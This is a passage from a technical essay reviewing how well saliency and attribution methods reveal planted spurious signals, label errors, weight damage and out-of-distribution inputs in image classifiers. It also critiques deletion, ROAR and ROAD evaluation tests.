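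The engineer could do this by assigning her films new diagnoses at random and printing a tag on each film whose new diagnosis is "pneumonia". A classifier that ignored the tag would have only about a 0.3% chance of getting at least 120 of 200 test films right. If hers gets 190 right, it almost certainly uses the tag.

The answer key must also cover places where a signal could have appeared. If one class has a mark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom, a network can recognise the second class because the top edge is empty. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all the regions that planting could change. They score a map by the share of attribution in that region $F$, where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$:

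$$\text{Attr}\%(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}.$$

With $r=0.5$ and a near-perfect classifier, this share should be close to 1. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, planting blur, dimming, colour shifts, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate, and on these, none of the five methods tested consistently gave a share close to 1. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for an evenly spread map. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. These results are much less encouraging than those for the sky and bamboo, and I give them more weight because the ground truth is more reliable.

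A classifier trained on random labels learns nothing about pneumonia, whereas the engineer's real classifier probably uses both the lungs and the tag, so she should also try values of $r$ between 0.5 and 1. The correct share of credit for the planted signal is then less certain. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values, the rule for dividing credit on which SHAP is based, to calculate that the signal should get at least $1.5-r$ of the credit in a near-perfect classifier, or 0.7 when $r=0.8$. Many of the maps gave it less than this minimum.

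### Wrong labels

For the second data bug, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels in the ordinary bird and dog dataset. They compared maps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the image correctly labelled and the other with it mislabelled. For every method, the two maps had an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. They conclude that these attributions might be ineffective for finding mislabelled examples.

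That conclusion is reasonable for someone judging the maps by eye, but the test has two gaps. First, the network may not have learned all the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was about 93%. If that figure was measured against the flipped labels, as training accuracy normally is, the network could have failed to learn up to about two-thirds of them. Its predictions for those images may not have changed, in which case a faithful map wouldn't be expected to change much either. Second, the test doesn't compare networks trained on identical labels from different random starts. If their maps typically had an SSIM of 0.99, a score of 0.73 would be a noticeable change.

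Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested explaining the loss, which depends on the label, instead of the class score. This helps less than one might hope. Let $z$ be a two-class network's score for "dog", and let $y$ be 1 if the label is "dog" and −1 if it is "bird". The usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$, and its gradient is

$$-\,\frac{y}{1+e^{yz}}\;\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

Changing the label only changes the number that multiplies the map. At $z=3$, that number is about −0.05 with the label "dog" and 0.95 with the label "bird". The mislabelled image has a much larger gradient, but normalising the maps and removing their signs makes them identical. The loss rises from 0.05 to 3.05, so the person cleaning the dataset can sort the images by loss without drawing any maps.

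### Overwritten weights

The model-bug experiment repeats the cascading randomisation test on VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation's explanations again barely changed when the upper layers were randomised. The same was true of several related methods: DeconvNet, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network; PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which try to separate signal from noise in the input; deep Taylor decomposition; and one variant of LRP. Other LRP rules behave differently. One, for example, is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks.

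Randomizing a classifier's top layer is a rather artificial debugging exercise, because its predictions already show that something is wrong. An explanation would be more useful if it helped an engineer tell damaged weights from bad labels when either had lowered accuracy by a few points. She could test that by damaging a small part of one layer until the accuracy matched that of a classifier trained on wrong labels.

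### Images from another dataset

For the test-time bug, the researchers took clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST and computed maps with a network trained on clothing. They then computed maps of the same pictures with networks trained on other data. The results for the network trained on MNIST digits were:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
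| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the attributions look similar but their rankings are essentially uncorrelated. That is accurate for the gradient and integrated gradients, but not for VarGrad or Guided Backpropagation.

The SSIM and the rank correlation disagree sharply here. If a person will look at the maps, the SSIM is a warning that a digit classifier can produce a normal-looking map of a shirt. The near-zero rank correlation for the gradient could mean that the networks use different evidence or, as in the randomisation tests, only that the maps are noisy. Training a second clothing network from a different random start would help distinguish between these explanations.

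The tester also has to choose which of a digit classifier's ten scores to explain, because the classifier has no class for shirts. A different choice could change the map.

The comparison also differs from the one a user would make. An engineer who receives a child's film has no classifier trained on children to compare with her adult one. She wants to know whether the film is unlike the training data. To test whether maps can tell her, a researcher could produce maps of familiar and unfamiliar films from the same classifier and see whether anyone can sort them. The Fashion-MNIST result supports the narrower warning that a sensible-looking map doesn't show that the classifier suits the image.

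### How to plant a bug

An engineer who wants to know whether a method would reveal her hospital tag can avoid most of these problems by planting a bug as follows.

1. **Choose a bug like the one you fear.** *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) asks that a planted signal be strong enough for the model to learn but still look natural. These aims can conflict. *What Do You See?* (2020) uses a backdoor, a small pattern that forces a misclassification wherever it appears, which gives a clear answer key but an unusually strong signal. *AttributionLab* (2023) builds a fully synthetic setting for better control, and concedes that it may look primitive beside real data. For the engineer, a printed tag on real films is natural enough.
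2. **Verify the bug without using explanations.** Test the classifier on tags alone, on films without tags and on films with the tags swapped. Swapping matters most because it makes the tag and the lungs disagree. In the bird and dog experiment, the equivalent would be birds on bamboo and dogs in the sky. If the classifier still follows the lungs, strengthen the bug by reassigning labels.
3. **Fix the answer key, the measure and the threshold before computing any maps.** Include every place where a tag could have appeared. Put a blank map, a white map, noise and an edge detector through the same scoring, and change the measure if any of them passes.
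4. **Train a bug-free twin.** As before, train it on the same films with the tags shuffled, and check that it ignores them.
5. **Compare the two classifiers' maps of the same films.** Repeat with several random starts, and count false alarms on the twin as well as misses on the planted classifier.

In an invented example, the tag covers 0.4% of the film. Method P puts 30% of its attribution on the tag for the planted classifier and 28% for the twin, while method Q puts 12% and 1% there. P highlights the tag more strongly, but it would raise a false alarm on almost any sound classifier. Q is the better detector, so the threshold should apply to the difference between the two classifiers' shares as well as to the share for one of them.

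Yang and Kim (2019) used twins in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects into scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. Removing the objects reduced the first network to guessing but left the second as accurate as before. They scored each method by how much more attribution it gave the objects in the first network than in the second. TCAV and GradCAM had the largest differences. A pasted dog became less and less important across a related series of networks, but Guided Backpropagation kept highlighting its edges. The plain gradient scored low on the comparison between the first two networks but well on two other measures, so the choice of measure matters even with a good twin.

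### What the tested attributions could show

| Bug | What the 2020 tests support | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Maps highlight the background | The network may also use the animals, and there is no bug-free twin |
| Wrong labels | Maps look similar with right and wrong labels | The network may not have learned every wrong label |
| Re-initialised weights | Some methods respond, but several modified backpropagation methods barely respond to the upper layers | Predictions reveal the bug anyway |
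| Images from another dataset | Maps can look normal, though pixel rankings often differ | Users have no second classifier for comparison |

Adebayo and colleagues say that their bug categories cover only standard supervised learning and may not capture bugs with several causes. In their study of 54 people, participants relied mainly on the predicted labels. The researchers caution that this might not hold for tasks less familiar than recognising dog breeds.

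Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledge that they concentrated on attributions, when other kinds of explanation might suit some bugs better. In a small trial, they ranked training examples by self-influence, which measures how much training on an example affects the model's own loss on it. For 50 mislabelled examples, they had to check an average of 11% of the training set, compared with about half in random order. TCAV also showed some promise for detecting the spurious background. They want much more testing before anyone relies on either method, but there is some supporting evidence from text classifiers. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), users were better at identifying planted words when a method combined feature attribution with influential training examples.

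## Detecting a spurious signal the user does not know about

A researcher who pastes bamboo behind thousands of dogs knows what a good map should highlight. The engineer with the radiograph classifier is in nearly as good a position, because she already suspects the hospital tag. She can edit the tags, rerun the classifier and use a map to support what she finds. If nobody had mentioned tags to her, she would have to learn from the explanations both that something was wrong and what it was.

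Finding a spurious signal that no one suspects is an open-ended search, whereas confirming a suspected one means answering a yes-or-no question about one feature. The unsuspected signal may not even be an object in the picture. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia classifier that based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital. Other researchers found a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers use saliency maps because they can't anticipate every artifact, so they most need explanations to discover signals they don't suspect.

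Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help users detect spurious signals, both suspected and unsuspected, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their motivating example, an engineer receives a network that detects knee arthritis and relies on a hospital tag she doesn't know about. They conclude that explanations can confirm a visible signal that the user already suspects, but are ineffective for detecting one she doesn't.

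### Making sure the model relies on the signal

The study used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. Each signal appeared only in images from one class, which the researchers call the aligned class. For the hand X-rays, this was the pre-puberty group.

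A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so Adebayo and colleagues measured its reliance with a spurious score. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the predicted class for an image without the signal, $x_c$ the same image with signal $c$ added, and $j$ the aligned class. The score is

$$SC_{c,j}=\Pr\big(\hat y(x_c)=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big).$$

Suppose a network assigns 160 clean films to groups other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag moves 144 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for at least one signal, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

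These cut-offs exclude the networks in between, which rely on the tag for some films and on the bones for others. The cut-off for normal networks is also looser than the engineer's own limit of one film in a hundred. A network with a score of 0.08 counts as normal, although the tag changes its decision on eight of every hundred films it would otherwise place in another group.

A high spurious score also doesn't show that the network ignores everything else. If the tag adds 10 points to the pre-puberty score and the bones add at most 3, the tag always determines the predicted class and the spurious score is 1, but the bones still affect the output. A faithful map of a tagged film would attribute some of the output to the bones, whereas the study's ground-truth explanation attributes all of it to the tag.

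### Three measures

With spurious and normal networks in hand, the researchers compared maps in the following ways. They used SSIM to measure similarity.

| Measure | Map | Compared with | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | Spurious model, image with the signal | Ground-truth explanation | The method reveals a signal the user suspects |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious model, image without the signal | Normal model, same image | The user won't notice that the model is defective |
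| False alarm (FAM) | Normal model, image with the signal | Spurious model, same image | The method may accuse a sound model |

A variant of the false alarm measure, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the ground-truth explanation for the spurious model. For the tag in the hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Method | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
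| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Adebayo and colleagues take the K-SSD scores as evidence that all four methods can reveal a known tag, and that Guided Backpropagation is the best at this but also the most prone to false alarms. The maps they print support the claim that the methods mark the tag, but the scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare each map with a ground-truth explanation that is black everywhere except on the tag. If the tag covers 3% of the film, a completely black map would score above 0.9 and beat every method in the table.

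The difference between K-SSD and FAM-GT is a fairer measure, which shows how much closer the map gets to the ground truth when the model relies on the tag. This difference is 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.09 for the gradient. In the dog photographs, the gradient scored 0.71 on K-SSD and 0.76 on FAM-GT, so its maps matched the "tag only" answer slightly better for the sound model than for the defective one.

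FAM has a different weakness, which is that similar maps of a tagged film don't always mean a false alarm. Two maps would cause one if they are alike because both highlight the tag, but they can also be alike because both trace the bones and neither highlights the tag.

### The blur

All four methods did much worse on the blurred background. On the hand X-rays, K-SSD fell to 0.21 for the gradient and 0.13 for Guided Backpropagation, and no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three datasets. The researchers conclude that the methods struggle with a non-visible signal even when the user knows about it.

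The drop from 0.65 to 0.21 probably reflects the size of the region that should be highlighted as well as the quality of the maps. The ground-truth explanation for the blur highlights the whole background, so it is mostly bright, and faint maps score poorly on SSIM, as they did in the bird and dog test. The ground-truth explanation for the tag highlights a smaller region, so SSIM favours faint maps.

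Another table for the blur, in the paper's appendix, gives 0.70 for the gradient and 0.92 for Guided Backpropagation under a label the paper doesn't define. If the label means similarity to the ground truth, the two tables contradict each other.

I still think the conclusion about blur is probably right, because Zhou and colleagues found a related weakness with a measure that doesn't depend on brightness. They trained groups of five networks that differed only in how visible the planted signal was, for example in the font size of a watermark. Apart from SHAP on watermarks, no method's share of attribution rose or fell consistently with visibility. SHAP was more effective on the more visible watermarks, but an engineer needs help with the signals she can't easily see.

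### What a weak similarity can support

The claim that maps don't reveal an unknown tag rests largely on CCM. The reasoning is that if a spurious model's maps of clean films look like a normal model's, nobody will suspect the spurious model. This is reasonable for Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.75. But Adebayo and colleagues describe SSIM scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The other three methods scored from 0.35 to 0.39, so their maps were only weakly similar and their CCM scores don't support the claim.

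Their low scores don't refute the claim either. Someone who receives one classifier can't compare its maps with those of a normal twin. A map could differ considerably from the twin's and still look like an ordinary map of a hand.

We also don't know why the maps differed. As in the randomisation tests, a different random start might be enough to explain it. To check, we would need the similarity between the maps of two normal models. If it were 0.38, the gradient's CCM of 0.37 would be ordinary variation between networks, and we could learn almost nothing about the tag from the maps of clean films. If it were 0.80, relying on the tag would have changed the maps even on films without a tag, and a reader who knew what normal maps look like might learn to spot the change. The researchers don't report this similarity, although they trained five networks for each condition and could have measured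 it without training any more.

They also note that FAM was usually higher than CCM and infer that the methods are better at raising false alarms than at warning a user about a defective model. I don't think the comparison shows this. Adding the same sharp-edged tag to a film gives any two maps one more thing in common, so we would expect FAM to be higher even for methods that mostly trace edges.

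Another problem with using CCM as the measure for unknown signals is that it assumes the user sees only images without the signal. A user who has never thought about tags may still look at films that have them. If one film in five has the tag and she inspects 20 at random, she has about a 1% chance of seeing no tagged film. If one film in a hundred has it, the chance is about 82%. On a tagged film, the classifier will usually predict the aligned class, so a map of its prediction explains the right output even if she has no special knowledge. But she might not realize that the bright letters in the corner matter.

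The same paper reports a blinded study with 200 participants that gives more direct evidence than CCM does of whether people notice.

### Concepts and training examples

TCAV has a more basic difficulty with unknown signals, because the user chooses which concepts to test. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six anatomical concepts, including finger joints and the wrist. The researchers compared sets of concept scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution.

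When they included the signal as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and stripes but not on the blur. When they left it out, the test found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models' scores for the anatomical concepts. This doesn't show that the scores were the same, since a test with little data can miss a real difference. But it is what one would expect, because TCAV tests for the signal only if the user supplies it as a concept.

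Automatic concept discovery could in principle remove the need for the user to name the signal to test for. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation separated the tag from the rest of the film in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and blur.

For training-point ranking, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more. The influence of training image $x_i$ on test image $x_t$ is

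$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Since this is hard to compute for a large network, they calculated it on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network.

When the test film was tagged, the spurious model's ranking placed more tagged training films near the top. An engineer who already suspected the tag could recognise this pattern. When the test films were clean, the researchers found no significant difference between the rankings of spurious and normal models.

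They also found that a common quality check for these rankings can be misleading. The check counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. A model that relies on the tag scores better on this check because all the tagged training films are in the pre-puberty group. The engineer would see a tagged pre-puberty film matched with other pre-puberty films and might take this as a sign that the classifier relies on the bones.

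### Replacing the user with a classifier

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion about unknown signals. Their method trains a second classifier to look at an explanation and guess whether it came from a spurious or normal model. For each planted signal:

1. They train 100 spurious models and 100 normal models from different random starts.
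2. They take 70 models from each group and generate explanations for images that the models weren't trained on.
3. They train the second classifier to tell the two groups' explanations apart.
4. They test it on explanations of other images from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is chance.

The score has a basis in information theory. If the second classifier $f$ sees equal numbers of explanations from each group, its average loss in bits is

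$$\text{loss}=1-D_{\text{JS}}+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big],$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different the two groups of explanations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the extra loss because $f$ isn't a perfect reader. With a perfect reader, the loss would give the divergence directly. The classifiers weren't usually good enough for this, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

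Using many normal models fills the gap left by CCM. The second classifier can succeed on new models only if spurious and normal models differ consistently across random starts.

The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. These are the scores for the square on images that didn't contain it, which is the situation CCM was meant to capture:

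| Explanation | dSprites, aligned class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, aligned class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Concept extraction | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The score of 0.53 is within the margin of error of chance, but most of the scores are clearly above chance. On 3dshapes, the second classifier could use integrated gradients maps of unrelated shapes, with no square in them, to identify a model that relied on the square. It did almost as well when the signal was noise, with at least 98% accuracy on every group of images.

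So explanations of clean images can contain information about a spurious signal. This contradicts the broad reading of the 2022 result, that a spurious model's explanations of clean images are no different from a normal model's. But the engineer may still be unable to use this information. Cardozo and colleagues say they see no obvious sign in the maps that a person could use to identify the spurious model.

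The second classifier was also trained on examples of the signal it was supposed to detect. Half of the 140 labelled models in its training set relied on the same square, in the same position, on the same kind of image. An engineer who could produce 70 classifiers that rely on the tag would already know about the tag. A stronger test would train the second classifier on models that rely on squares or stripes, then test whether it could detect a model that relies on noise.

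The second classifier could also be using a shortcut of its own. The two groups of models had different training images, which could affect the maps in ways that have little to do with reliance on the square, such as making them fainter overall. A high score means only that the explanations differ, so the engineer would still need to find out how.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise CCM by testing it on artificial maps. A heatmap designed to separate the two kinds of model scored 0.991 and one made of pure noise scored 0.996, so CCM could hardly distinguish them. EDS scored the same maps 0.82 and 0.51. These results are a good reason to always include a noise baseline. But SSIM between two unrelated noise images is normally close to zero, so a score of 0.996 probably means the values in the maps were very small compared with the constants in the SSIM formula. That problem can't have affected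 the original study's scores of around 0.4 as much.

### Guaranteed reliance and false alarms

The spurious score checks whether a model relies on the spurious signal after training, whereas Zhou and colleagues guarantee that reliance in advance by reassigning the labels. When the new labels are fully random, the bones in the image don't help predict them, so they can't contribute to the model's accuracy.

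With that guarantee, they could track the attribution maps during training. As a network's accuracy rises, it must be relying more on the signal, so its maps should place more attribution there. SHAP maps of watermarks did this fairly consistently, but for the other methods and signals the trend was slight or noisy. A method that misses a growing dependence on a planted signal is unlikely to find one that occurs naturally. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise developers to do a "dry run" of any explanation method on models that are certain to use known features before applying it to the real model.

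An explanation method can miss a spurious signal or report one that the model doesn't rely on. Yang and Kim designed their benchmark, BAM, to measure the second kind of error. Besides comparing pairs of networks, they tested single networks on images with pasted objects that hardly mattered to the networks' predictions.

In one test, objects were pasted into scenes so that every object appeared in every type of scene, and a network was trained to name the scene. The objects carried no information about the answer and covered parts of the scene that did. Removing them made the network more confident in 86.7% of the images it had classified correctly. A sound method should therefore give less attribution to a pasted object than to the patch of scene behind it. The false positive rate is the share of images in which a method fails to do this, and random scoring gets about 50%. GradCAM and the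 plain gradient had the lowest rates.

The other test needs no special training data. Yang and Kim started with a picture of a dog and adjusted its pixels until adding the picture to an image barely changed the network's output, while keeping the dog recognisable. In one example, the change in the output had a size of 0.2, compared with 31.9 for the output itself. The attribution in the region where the dog was added should therefore stay about the same. But it rose by more than 10% in over 80% of images for most methods other than GradCAM and the gradient. Methods that multiply by the input are especially prone to this error.

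The gradient looks much safer in these results than it does under FAM. I would give more weight to BAM here because it measures attribution to the irrelevant object itself, while FAM measures the similarity of the whole picture.

Zhou and colleagues object that BAM doesn't guarantee that a network relies on the object. Even if a dog appears in only some types of scene, a network could still name the scene from the background alone. Yang and Kim partly checked this. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, so that network did use the dog. When the dog appeared in every scene, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The objection applies less to the false positive tests, which depend on the object being unimportant.

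### Searching for signals nobody has named

Newer work mostly no longer asks a user to spot an unknown signal in the map of a single image, and some of it looks in the training data instead. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a red patch in training images as a shortcut, and the network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A GradCAM map of one of these sheep couldn't reveal the patch, because the image didn't contain it. The patch stood out when the researchers traced the error to the most influential training image and mapped which of its pixels mattered.

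This partly answers the 2022 finding that training-point ranking was not useful on clean test images. An engineer who starts from a clean film that the classifier misclassifies may find the tag, provided her method highlights pixels in the training films rather than only ranking the films.

A second approach looks for patterns that recur across explanations of many inputs. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the segments of sound that explain a classifier's decisions, caption them with several audio-language models, and use a language model to identify recurring concepts. They report that this reliably uncovers learned shortcuts, such as using laughter to predict applause. The user doesn't have to suspect the shortcut beforehand, but the captioning models must be able to recognise and name the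 sound behind it, so they might miss a faint hum from one brand of microphone.

For images, SpRAy clusters the attribution maps of many examples, so films with bright corners would form their own cluster. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy with little data and very few examples that broke the spurious correlation. It performed poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size. The engineer would probably face these conditions if almost every sick patient in her data came from the same hospital.

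Other methods try to describe the signal in words or isolate it inside the network. *UNBOX* (2026) refines a text description using only the classifier's output probabilities, without the training data or the network's internals. Its examples include a daisy classifier that focuses on background vegetation, but this evidence is qualitative. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a vision model's internal activations into separate concepts, uses gradients to find suspicious ones without any labels for the bias, and then tests whether suppressing them helps. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) finds minimal sets of concepts that are enough to preserve or change a prediction, but it chooses them from a fixed vocabulary. If "hospital tag" isn't in that vocabulary, the method can't identify the tag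 as the signal, and TCAV has the same limitation.

A candidate found in any of these ways still needs checking. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, separates the two steps. It first looks for attributes $a$ that change the probability of a label $y$ in the training data:

$$P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y).$$

If 30% of all chest X-rays show pneumonia but 80% of those with a certain tag do, the tag is correlated with pneumonia. A cloudy patch in the lung is also correlated with pneumonia, but it is a real sign of the disease, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which correlations are spurious. The model may have learned only some of these correlations, so the second step is a causal test of which ones it relies on.

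The 2022 finding has held up best as a warning about how people use explanations. An engineer who sees nothing strange in a few maps has little reason to conclude that her classifier is sound. The stronger claim, that explanations of clean images contain no information about an unknown signal, has not held up, at least on simple synthetic images. The newer methods look promising for suggesting what to test, but most of the evidence for them comes from shortcuts that the researchers planted or could already recognise.

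## Removing features to test claims about inputs and outputs

Another common task is to explain which parts of an input drive a particular output. If a saliency map attributes the pneumonia score mostly to the hospital tag, covering the tag should lower the score more than covering almost anything else. Deletion tests check these predictions. They don't require a ground-truth explanation, so an evaluator can run them on any trained classifier, and they remain popular. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses them to compare attribution methods, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on the test scores.

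### The deletion test

1. Compute a map and rank the features, which may be pixels or patches, from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a fixed value, such as grey, and record the classifier's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue for $L$ steps.
4. Average the fall in output over the steps, and then over many images.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary, the area over the perturbation curve:

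$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle .$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $f$ is the output, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. A good map should get a high value, or a low one if the tester removes the least relevant features first. In an insertion test, the tester instead starts from a blank image and restores the top-ranked features.

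Suppose a film has four features, with brightness from −1 (black) through 0 (grey) to 1 (white). The tag has brightness 1, a lung patch 0.5, the heart 0.8 and a shoulder bone 0.5. A linear classifier gives them weights of 4, 6, 2.5 and 2, so they add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a score of 10. Gradient times input ranks them in that order, while the plain gradient puts the lung patch ahead of the tag. Replacing features with grey gives these scores:

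| Features removed | Gradient times input | Gradient | Worst order | Average of all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AOPC | 6.0 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The last column is the random-order control. The score falls to zero under every order, so the fall means little until we compare it with the fall under a random order. One film also isn't enough, because four of the 24 possible orders score 5.8 or more, so a random order would match the gradient one time in six.

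An occlusion test can instead remove one feature at a time, putting each back before removing the next, and check whether the attributions correlate with the changes in output. Tomsett and colleagues call this correlation faithfulness. In the example, it is 1 for gradient times input and about 0.68 for the gradient. This version misses features that can substitute for each other. If the film has two tags and the classifier needs only one, covering either tag alone doesn't change the output, but covering both would.

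### Inputs the classifier has never seen

The main confound is that a film with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the holes themselves, regardless of what they cover. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their ImageNet network was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs, but only 0.5% accurate when they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

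The replacement value matters even for a linear classifier, which can't be confused in this way. In the four-feature example, replacing features with black instead of grey makes the score fall by 8 for the tag, 9 for the lung patch, 4.5 for the heart and 3 for the shoulder. The gradient now has a higher AOPC than gradient times input (14.4 against 14.2), which reverses the result for grey even though the classifier and the film are the same. Both rankings are correct, because gradient times input orders the features by the effect of replacing them with grey and the gradient orders them by the effect of replacing them with black.

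Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for linear models in general, replacing pixels with zero favours gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and lowering the score fastest would require reversing the gradient's order. The main point still holds, because the average effect of the noise depends only on the weights and not on the pixel values.

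Deletion rankings of more than 15 attribution methods on an ImageNet network changed substantially across 11 replacements for the removed features. Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. The stable rankings may therefore show only which attribution maps restore a recognisable picture fastest.

A more natural filling can put back the evidence it was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If software fills in the deleted snow to match its surroundings, it paints more snow, which the classifier can still use. Software trained on one hospital's films might likewise paint the hospital's tag back in. Among existing replacements, Picard and colleagues found that those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose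 a replacement image optimised so that the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero. It achieved a better trade-off, but each network needs its own.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with the unfamiliar images. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the result. If the map found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate on test images altered in the same way.

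The experiments used ImageNet, the bird photographs of Birdsnap and the food photographs of Food 101, with five ResNet-50 training runs per condition. The controls were a random choice of pixels and an edge detector. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random pixels on every dataset and at every level of removal, and they did no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't improve their results. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had matched the bird and dog answer key poorly, did far better than random pixels.

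The three basic maps may have failed partly because the original ranking leaves pixels with strongly negative attributions until last. Squaring the attributions ranks pixels by size instead, and this was enough to put the maps slightly ahead of random, without averaging any noisy copies.

Later work found other reasons to doubt the ranking. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, 2022) trained networks to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 using only the pattern of removed pixels. Some reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full photographs. As with the animals cut out of photographs, the outline of the removed area reveals the class, so a map can score worse on ROAR because it is precise.

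Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the holes harder to recognise. They ranked eight methods by removing the most relevant pixels first and again by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings after retraining rose from −0.01 with the average colour as the filling to 0.61 with the new filling. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much, so Rong and colleagues dropped it and cut the computing time by about 99%.

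Greater consistency doesn't make the rankings correct. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running both tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its method caught up with GradCAM on ROAR after smoothing.

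This is probably because solid holes destroy more information than scattered ones. When Song and colleagues blanked half the pixels of each bird photograph at random, a retrained network was still 71% accurate. When they blanked one random rectangle of the same total area, accuracy was 28%. They didn't use a network to choose the pixels in either case. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels, so the shape of the holes may explain part of those two methods' better results. Randomly scattered pixels are therefore too weak a control for maps that remove solid regions.

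### Information in the data and reliance in the model

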